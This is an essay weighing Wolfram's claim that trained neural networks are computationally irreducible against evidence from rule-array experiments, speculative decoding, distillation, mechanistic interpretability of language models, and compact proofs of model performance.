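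Wolfram doesn't appear to have changed his mind. Wolfram Media (2025) reissued the essay as a book with the same section headings. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) still writes that we don't yet scientifically understand how language models represent ideas, though "yet" suggests more hope of an explanation than his argument does. But his later experiments give reasons to doubt parts of that argument.

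### What training selects for

Training rewards correct outputs rather than clarity, but the standard for "correct" can be loose or strict. In the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025), Wolfram mutated the table of a single four-color rule that applied everywhere in the row. The goal was a row with three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. The patterns were irregular early in the search, but the irregular parts shrank as the errors fell. After about 4,000 mutations, the rule reached the goal exactly, with an almost completely simple pattern.

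A second goal was to have all four colors equally common after 50 steps. Some rules that mutation found reached equality only at that step, and changing one starting cell typically ruined the result. Wolfram then had the program also test each mutated rule with a few cells changed, and reject it if it did worse than before on any of these tests. The exact solutions that passed these tests were often simple, but complicated patterns returned when he allowed even slightly inexact results.

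The solutions of 2024 may therefore be messy partly because Wolfram required little of them. A network that must handle millions of varied examples faces something closer to the stricter test.

That comparison is only rough, though, because a single four-color rule has only 64 table entries, which leaves far less room for irregular solutions than a rule array or a large network does. Language models also rarely reach the exactness that favored the simple solutions.

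### Complicated to look at

Wolfram has no proof that any of his trained arrays is irreducible. He infers it from how complicated their patterns look, and writes only that we "can expect" the processes to be irreducible. This inference is unreliable because a pattern can look intricate and still have a very fast shortcut, as rule 90's does. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (Wolfram, July 2026) counts 8,934 Turing machines with three states and two colors that correctly add 1 to any number. Some of them seem to do this in an absurdly complicated way, but closer inspection shows that their patterns are regularly nested. Whether a problem appears to have a shortcut also depends on how it is written down. The game that Zwirn describes seemed to lose its shortcut when researchers rewrote its rules.

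A more basic problem is that a complicated solution doesn't imply complicated behavior. For inputs in its training set, the array that learned f has a shortcut, which is to compute f(x) directly. Likewise, anyone who knows that a pattern dies after 50 steps can say whether it is still alive at step 40 without running it. The hand-built array has the same lifetime as the messy ones, so these experiments show that mutation finds complicated ways of doing simple things.

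Wolfram may be right about starting rows with many black cells, since nobody has a shorter description of what the array does with them. Language models are also a harder case than f, because Wolfram chose f and could write it down, but nobody can write down a formula for the right next word.

### Mutation and gradient descent

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent rather than random mutation. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together in the direction that reduces it fastest. Rules in an array can't change by tiny amounts, so as a rough equivalent, Wolfram's program tested every possible single switch at each stage and made the best one. This is slow. In an array with 50 positions and 50 steps, there are 2,500 possible switches and testing each takes 2,500 cell updates, so choosing one switch takes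 about 6.25 million updates.

This method found a solution to the lifetime problem that Wolfram himself calls "mechanical" when it started from the same rule everywhere. That is a difficulty for his argument, because a different search on the same problem produced the kind of solution that mutation normally misses. On the function f, the method got stuck from almost any starting point. Real gradient descent does learn f, so the method is a poor substitute for it.

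The program also keeps mutations that make no difference, so positions that don't affect the result gradually fill up with random rules. Wolfram's maps of the f array show whole regions of such positions. The array can therefore look more random than the part that affects the result. Removing the random rules that have no effect wouldn't make the irregular pattern of black cells disappear, but it would be an obvious first step for anyone trying to explain the pattern.

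The comparison with real networks still has some basis, because the hundred-weight network, which Wolfram trained in the standard way, is also hard to follow. This is evidence that gradient descent can produce confusing networks, but plotting the values and finding them confusing is a weak test of whether an explanation exists.

### Why a messy process can be reliable

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes explaining a behavior as producing a "human-understandable narrative" for it. A process can have such a narrative for the feature people care about even if its details look impossible to explain. The best example is in his 2026 essay on bugs.

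Wolfram looked for three-color automata that double their input, so that a block of n colored cells eventually becomes a block of 2n. One of them fills the colored region with an irregular pattern and takes about 9n steps to settle, with fluctuations that look random. Testing it on many values of n can't rule out a failure at a larger one. The essay describes a Turing machine that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

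For the doubling automaton, though, Wolfram found an argument that covers every n. A white edge on the right of the pattern either stays put or moves left, so the pattern can never spread past it. The edge could still stop while the pattern inside repeats forever, but only if one of the two colors inside disappeared. That cannot happen because those colors follow Rule 122, under which a black cell in one row always leads to a black cell in the next. The pattern therefore has to settle, and the automaton doubles every input.

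Someone who knows this argument may still have to run the automaton to find the color of a particular cell at step 500, but they know why the automaton always works. Wolfram expects people to lack that kind of explanation for trained networks.

Wolfram would call this a pocket of reducibility, and his argument allows for those. The disagreement is over whether the pockets in a trained network will include the reasons it succeeds. There is some reason to think they will, because training selects a system for meeting a goal, whereas a rule picked at random has no particular connection to any goal. Wolfram comes close to conceding this in the 2025 essay, where he writes that systems achieve simple purposes by tapping into pockets of reducibility.

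Luck is also a less plausible explanation for a large network than for a rule array. The single-cell inputs for f are few enough to list, so the array could get each one right for a different reason, like the network that reproduces a table of coin tosses. Suppose a large network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions that were not in its training data. Coin tosses would match all the answers about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts, so something in the weights must connect the new questions with the old ones. That connection may be too long for a person to grasp. Wolfram could therefore be right that some networks have no explanation we could use, but the reason would be that the explanation is too long, not that the network merely happens to work.

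### Power without mystery

The proposed trade-off equates understanding a system with predicting it. In the essay on bugs, Wolfram asks why anyone would run a program if they could completely foresee what it will do. But people who understand long division still use calculators, because knowing the method doesn't give them the answer.

A computer processor is a stronger counterexample. It can run Rule 30 or any other program that fits in its memory, so its behavior can be as hard to predict as anything in Wolfram's book. Engineers designed its parts and can still explain what those parts do, though they can't guarantee the result of every program that someone might run on it.

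The And+Xor arrays provide evidence of a tradeoff between readability and size. The readable array for Rule 30's function is larger than the unreadable ones, but all of them compute exactly the same function, so it loses no power. For a network with trillions of weights, a large enough increase in size could still make the readable version impractical. Wolfram also observes that strong guardrails on language models typically seem to reduce their power, but he gives no measurements.

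Wolfram's account of where networks get their power is also in some tension with his view of what they do well. According to Wolfram, machine learning typically fails when a task requires following a particular irreducible computation step by step, and succeeds at many "human-like" tasks. A stripped-down transformer that he trained by mutation could continue a sine wave far beyond its training data, but not a more complicated curve. If networks do best where the task itself is reducible, they may not need irreducible computation to succeed, even if training tends to produce it. Wolfram grants that reducible solutions might have been enough. His evidence that training doesn't find them comes from his mutation experiments.

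### Whether learning uses up the shortcuts

In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) introduce a language model of the same name, built from artificial neurons that interact in a way loosely based on the brain. They propose in an appendix that any efficient system of this general type will be computationally irreducible, so that nobody can systematically predict or even approximate its results with less computation than running it takes.

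Suppose a physical process P solves a problem, and a simulation S(P) gives nearly the same answer with less effort. They expect a learning system to end up using S(P). For example, electrons moving through a network of resistors solve a set of equations. A system that learned to solve the same equations would use Ohm's law rather than simulate each electron. By the end of learning, the system should already be using all the available shortcuts.

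All the examples are hypothetical, and training doesn't generally work this way. It reduces errors and usually doesn't reward saving computation. Kimi K3 does about the same amount of computation for a token whether the next word is easy or hard to predict. Approximations that need less computation also exist in practice. When Wolfram rounded the weights of his small network to a limited set of values, it still worked.

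Even a system with no shortcuts left could be easy to explain. A calculation with Ohm's law is far easier to understand than the movements of billions of electrons, and the binary-digit test for Rule 90 is very fast and informative. If learning did remove all unnecessary work, the result might be easier to understand, because everything left would matter. Kosowski and colleagues don't regard irreducibility as a barrier to explanation. They present their model as interpretable by design, and report that particular connections between neurons grow stronger whenever the text concerns a particular concept.

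### Whether words are too coarse

Cheng argued from the failure of expert systems that no complete set of readable rules for a language model exists, and describes Wolfram's view as a similar intuition supported by a different argument. Cheng goes further and claims that a model's valuable abilities are the ones that cannot be explained. Cheng suggests this is because skill involves many quantities that continuously depend on each other, while words and rules are discrete.

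The main illustration is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the knife has gone, which depends on how hard he just pushed. Cheng thinks no list of if-then rules, however long, could capture this, and that the billions of parameters in a language model influence each other in the same way, with no clear chain of causes.

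A forward pass doesn't fit this description, because each layer depends only on earlier ones and the computer rounds every value. Even a system whose parts all depend on each other can be described. The planets all pull on each other continuously, and Newton's law of gravitation describes that pull in one line. Needing a long calculation to work out the consequences is different from being unable to state the rule.

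Cheng also appeals to Gödel's theorem to argue that a language model couldn't explain itself. But the theorem doesn't prevent a program from containing a full description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. Cheng does support research that explains parts of a model, which would make little sense if no useful ability could be explained.

### Explaining how the network came about

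Doerig and colleagues accept that neuroscientists may have to run a model of the brain to find out what it predicts. This is a reasonable view of prediction, because a network can predict the results of an experiment precisely even if nobody can summarize the network in words. But explanations needn't come only from running the model. Researchers can also train networks with different structures, tasks or data and compare how well each one matches recordings from the brain. This lets them study how changing each of these factors affects the match, which they can't learn by running one finished network.

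Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had already made a similar suggestion in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. They therefore proposed explaining networks by their architecture, training data and learning rule, and suspected that the brain's rules for learning and development would also be easier to understand than its finished connections.

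This kind of explanation is well suited to showing what a whole family of networks has in common. It could show, for instance, why networks that start from different random weights all learn to do the same task. Wolfram's remark about the stones is a similar explanation, since it accounts for the wall by how someone built it.

The recipe has two weaknesses as an explanation of one network. It is short only if we leave out the training data, which is usually far larger than the code. Like the one-line rule for Rule 30, it may also take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. Someone who wants to know what the network would have done with different training examples may have to train it again.

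The recipe also doesn't determine how the finished network works. The 30 parity networks that He and colleagues trained had the same design and task but didn't all carry the parity in the same way. To find out how a particular network does it, someone has to examine that network's internals. Researchers have recovered whole algorithms from several small networks this way.

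## Shortcuts found in trained networks

Engineers already predict much of what large language models write with far less computation than the models use, but most of their methods explain nothing. Researchers who recover a network's algorithm often save no computation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction that separates these two achievements in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. An account of a network is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the values inside the network. For instance, the feed-forward twin that He and colleagues built is behaviorally faithful to the recurrent network at a delay of two ticks, but it computes its outputs through different steps.

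### Letting a small model guess

Speculative decoding makes a large language model write faster without changing what it writes. When the model always picks its most probable token, the method works like this:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one forward pass, which gives its own top choice at every position.
3. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the large model's choice, and puts the large model's token there instead.
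4. The small model starts a new draft from that point.

The large model can check several tokens at once because the draft already supplies the text that each prediction depends on. If the model wrote the same tokens by itself, it would need one pass for each.

Random sampling needs a subtler test. Let q be the probability that the small model gives to a drafted token and p the probability that the large model gives to it. The program accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection it draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates higher than the small one does, in proportion to the difference. With three possible words, the sums might look like this:

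| Word | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The totals equal the large model's own probabilities, so a reader has no way to tell that a small model was involved. Here the draft passes 80% of the time. If every drafted token passes with probability α, independently of the others, a draft of γ tokens yields on average

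(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens per pass of the large model. For α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, that is about 3.4.

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, from the turn of 2025, gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90%, depending on the topic. The drafter is one extra layer attached to a 61-layer model, and it guesses a single token ahead. By the formula, each pass should yield 1.85 to 1.9 tokens, and DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.8 times. The 2025 paper EAGLE-3 reports speed-ups of up to 6.5 times with a method that drafts several tokens at a time.

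One layer can often predict which token 61 layers will produce, with the help of values that the large model has just computed for the earlier text. EAGLE-3's drafter also uses such values. The large model still processes every token, including drafted ones that the program then discards, so the total work goes up slightly, but the sequential depth falls. At DeepSeek's rates, a 500-token answer takes about 270 passes in a row instead of 500.

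Saving work as well would require trusting the drafts without checking them, and the errors would soon add up. If each drafted token has a 90% chance of matching, the chance that 500 in a row all match is about 1 in 10²³.

The average acceptance rate also doesn't show which tokens are hard to predict. Suppose a model reads a long string of random bits and writes, "The number of ones in this string is odd." A drafter that knows the phrasing but can't compute parity will get the first eight words right every time and the last word half the time, for an acceptance rate of 94%, even though the last word is the only one that requires computing parity. High acceptance rates are therefore good evidence that most of what a language model writes has a shortcut, at least for someone with access to its recent internal values, but a small remainder may have none.

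### Training a smaller network to imitate a larger one

A smaller model can also take over the whole job. In distillation, engineers train a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, or it may simply train on text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek did the latter in January 2025, when it trained several small models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. Their scores, as percentages of correct answers, were:

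| Model | Weights used per token | Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

These scores set a minimum on how often two models agree. On the easier mathematics problems, R1 and the 7-billion-weight student must both be right at least 90% of the time, since 97.3 + 92.8 − 100 = 90.1. The student therefore usually reaches the teacher's answer with about a fifth of the computation per token, though the difference per problem also depends on how much each model writes. On the competition problems, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 35%. The science questions have four options each, so the smallest student does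 little better than guessing.

Kosowski and colleagues proposed that nobody could even approximate the results of an efficient learning system with less computation. The student models distilled from R1 are evidence against this for easy problems, unless R1 was inefficient to begin with, which may well be true.

A student network that gives the same right answers as its teacher may have learned the task without learning how the teacher does it, just as two people who know arithmetic will agree on sums without having studied each other. Checking whether the student repeats the teacher's mistakes would be a better test. Samuel Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that students often differ noticeably from their teachers, even when the students are large enough to match them exactly.

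A student network is not an explanation by itself, because it has billions of weights of its own and this kind of training does not reward it for following the teacher's internal steps.

### Answers that are settled early

Reasoning models write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested how early the final answer becomes predictable in two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It used probes, small programs trained to read one fact from a network's internal values, to predict which option the model would choose. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on a general knowledge test, at similar accuracy, and about 30% on difficult graduate-level science questions.

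Two simple functions show why the saving might vary so much. A program that reads 100 bits one at a time to check whether most are ones can stop after finding 51 ones, and it can make a good guess much earlier. A program that computes the parity of 100 random bits can guess correctly only half the time until it reads the last bit. Some questions put to a language model may resemble the majority task, and others the parity task.

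A probe still needs the large model to run up to the point where it reads the values, so it can save only the computation after that point. It also predicts only which of a few options the model will produce, which is much less than predicting the text. A successful probe doesn't show what caused the model to produce that option. On the easy questions, though, the result does show that some steps of the written reasoning weren't necessary to reach the answer.

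### A network that adds on a circle

None of these shortcuts required anyone to understand a network. The standard example of a network that people did come to understand is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. It was trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it matched its training examples but failed on most other pairs, as if it had memorized the examples. After much more training, it got nearly all pairs right.

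The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. It turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number that sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two angles, it uses multiplication, by the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and the matching formula for the sine. Its neurons compute these products approximately. Finally, every candidate answer c receives a score that is close to a weighted sum of

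cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1.

This account explains why the network needs several values of k. With only one, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could reverse their order. With all five, weighted equally for simplicity, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59, because a wrong answer that does well on one circle does badly on another. Removing the circle with k = 52 changes the scores to 4 and 3.24, which shrinks the margin by about two-thirds.

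The account therefore predicts that removing any of the five frequencies will make the network worse, and that removing everything else will do no harm. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss rose when they removed any one of the five and fell when they removed all the other frequencies at once. Someone who had only the trace of a run would have had no reason to expect this. The account also implies that turning the circles for a by the angle that stands for 1 should raise the answer by 1 for every pair of inputs.

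The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found in the network is useless as a shortcut for predicting its outputs. They knew before they started that they could predict the outputs by adding the two inputs and subtracting 113 if the sum was 113 or more. Their work showed how the network computes the answer.

The explanation also may not apply to another network. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that some networks trained on the same task use a noticeably different method. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior, then check whether the internal values of one network's variants are easy to tell apart from those of the other's.

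Sun and Toneva first tried this on six algorithms they had written by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms scored an average of 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the counting ones. Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end in "Mary". Models in the Pythia family matched one another at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, but mostly didn't match models in the GPT-2 family, which do the same task. So for this task, explaining the smallest of these Pythia models may be enough to explain the largest. Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that larger models use more components even where the algorithm stays the same.

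### Tracing a large model's steps

Researchers studying the addition network could look for a known piece of mathematics, but those studying a language model first have to decide what to count as a part. Anthropic (2023) argued against using neurons, the obvious choice, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Anthropic and others turned to sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept.

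Rewriting a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder loses information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a whole calculation would require inserting autoencoders at several layers.

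In March 2025 Anthropic applied a related method, circuit tracing, to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a replacement for the model's blocks of neurons, built from about 30 million features. For each prompt they studied, they drew a graph of how features affected other features and the output. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas to the output "Austin". To check this, they swapped the Texas features for California ones inside the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

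This is the kind of what-if answer Woodward asks for. It also shows that the model goes through Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. The output alone doesn't show this, since a model could have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same most likely token as the original on about half the texts. The method makes each graph add up exactly by inserting corrections, called error nodes, wherever the replacement and the original differ. These nodes influence the output but have no interpretation. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original run as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another.

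### Going back to the neurons

A replacement network may itself create some of the error it is supposed to account for. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore traced circuits through the original neurons, and found that a circuit required no more neurons than it would have required features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. On Anthropic's task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, they could change the answer by adjusting small groups of neurons.

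In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes the broader claim that the field misread its own founding examples. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

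Cammarata, of Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. When a neuron appears to mix unrelated jobs, its development during training often explains why. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

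Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A companion paper supplies firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model with 35 billion weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
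- Short descriptions, which AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron, predicted whether it would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of what could be repaired.

The last of these is the most relevant to explanation, because it replaces the neuron with its description and checks whether the model still works. The other two are easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and its description is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The description will flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and the neuron will fire in only about one of them. A 2.9% rise in loss can also be a large setback. By the scaling curve given earlier, with α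 = 0.3, a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7, it would be like replacing the model with one a little over half the size.

The results may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading a one-line description of each of those 286,000 neurons, at one per second, would take more than three days for a single token. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold, so the increase varies a great deal between families.

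Researchers working with Anthropic asked what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", though someone who looked only at the inputs would call it a mixture.

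Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations of neurons by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons chosen using these interpretations steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

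Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds it interesting but not a reason to change one's views much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to predict networks' behavior, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

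One expert who says 90% and another who says 0.01% could both be right, because knowing what each part does is different from knowing what the parts do together. Each unit in the recurrent network of He and colleagues performs one simple operation, but it takes some algebra to see that together they copy the first unit. Knowing what every cell does in Rule 30 hasn't been enough to settle whether the center column ever repeats. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

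### What the unexplained part might be

All these methods leave something unexplained, whether the three in four prompts without a satisfying graph, the error nodes, or the 27% of repairable damage that the neuron descriptions don't repair. Wolfram would expect this, since he thinks only pockets of a trained network can be explained, but his critics can say that the work is unfinished.

Recent results slightly support the critics. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If the figure for a modern model really is near 90%, most of what looked inexplicable three years ago could be explained with better tools. But the two projects used different models and standards, so part of the increase could come from a change in what people count as an explanation.

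Past progress is also a poor guide to future progress, because researchers explain the easy cases first. A prompt about state capitals, for example, has intermediate steps that anyone can name. The remaining three-quarters of the prompts are presumably different from the first quarter, or the method would have worked on more of them. They might need longer explanations or different concepts, or they might have no explanation shorter than the trace.

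Some of what remains unexplained reflects what researchers choose to work on. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most research covers only fragments of the original aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific practical problems. If few people are trying to explain a network in full, it will stay unexplained even if it is reducible.

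The explained part may also be smaller than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It reports that several popular methods also produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The explanation tested by swapping Texas for California does fairly well by this standard, because a false account would have been unlikely to predict "Sacramento". A persuasive label for a neuron does not meet the standard if nobody has switched off or altered the neuron to test it.

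*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole field and lists several of these difficulties among its open problems. Explanations are incomplete and hard to scale to larger models, and they may fail on new kinds of input or under deliberate attack. Findings about a replacement network may not hold for the original. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values can yield different features, which makes it harder to treat any one set as the network's real parts. The survey warns that partial understanding can create false confidence.

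New kinds of input matter most to people who want explanations for safety. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but notes that one original aim was to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text could miss what the neuron does on the rare input someone is worried about.

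None of these findings can show that the remainder is irreducible. That would take a kind of proof that nobody has found even for Rule 30. A good explanation would show only that the part it covered is reducible. Failed attempts to explain the remainder are some evidence that it is irreducible. They would be stronger evidence if people had tried for decades with many different methods, but serious attempts on large language models go back only a few years.

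Even if someone proved that there is no shortcut for computing some of a model's outputs, people might still be able to understand why the model produces them, just as Wolfram understands why his doubling automaton always works.

The dispute would be easier to judge if explanations had to produce predictions whose accuracy and compute use someone could measure. The Alignment Research Center is working toward this. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of using a network's learned structure to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically, without having seen it fail.

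## Explanations judged against the cost of running the network

If every input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the parity chain outputs 1 exactly half the time, and we can see this without running it. Flipping the first bit always flips the output, so in each pair of strings that differ only in the first bit, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. Someone who didn't know how the chain works could run it on random strings and average the results. After 10,000 runs their answer would typically be off by about 0.005, and each further digit of accuracy would take 100 times as many runs.

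Reasoning of this kind also works when the average is less obvious. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, and let q be the probability that the bits so far contain an odd number of ones. After the next bit,

new q = 0.9·q + 0.1·(1 − q)

Starting from 0.1, this gives 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 and, after the fifth bit, 0.336. For 100 bits, 99 such steps give a probability of outputting 1 that is below one half by about one part in 10 billion. Detecting that difference by running the chain on random strings would take on the order of 10¹⁹ runs.

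This suggests judging an explanation by whether it yields facts about a network's behavior with less computation than running the network on many inputs. An explanation can pass this test without providing a shortcut for any single run. For example, a cell of Rule 30 is black exactly half the time when the starting row is random, even though nobody knows a fast way to find its color for a particular starting row. Apparently, a short argument can establish a system's average behavior even when individual cases are hard to predict.

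### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied such a test to 151 small transformers they had trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly.

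The researchers then looked for shorter proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the amount of calculation is a fair measure of the proof's length. With no calculation, one can prove only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof.

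Finding something in between required knowing how the networks work. Each has a single attention step, which mixes information from the four numbers in proportions that depend on their size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share by about 3.4, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times the share of a 40. The network then copies whatever dominates the mixture to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using these facts, Gross and colleagues could restrict one proof to sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and cover the remaining sequences by argument. Other proofs used more of the explanation and needed even less calculation:

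| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in handling errors | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Across their 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when that understanding was more faithful.

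The shortest proofs guarantee much less than the true accuracy because the explanation is only approximately right. For instance, weights that should be zero are small and look like noise. Someone writing a proof can't assume these errors cancel, so they have to allow for the worst combination. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Some proofs that used crude bounds on the leftover errors guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it should get worse as networks gain more parts.

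*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading causal explanations of a network, regardless of how people found them, and lists two later papers that use the method. The method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, qualities that a persuasive label for a neuron can easily lack.

### Competing with random sampling

Brute force is easy to beat, though, and most people don't need a guarantee. Anyone content with a good estimate would run the network on a sample of inputs. For one of these small transformers, 10,000 random inputs would usually give the accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points.

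The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses random sampling as the standard to meet. If a network's outputs have variance V, averaging N random runs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, so an error of ε²·V takes 1/ε² runs. The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, reasoning about the network's structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling with about the same amount of computation.

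More exactly, the conjecture is that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of its weights has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for every ε:

1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the outputs, where both are averages over random contexts c.
3. G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

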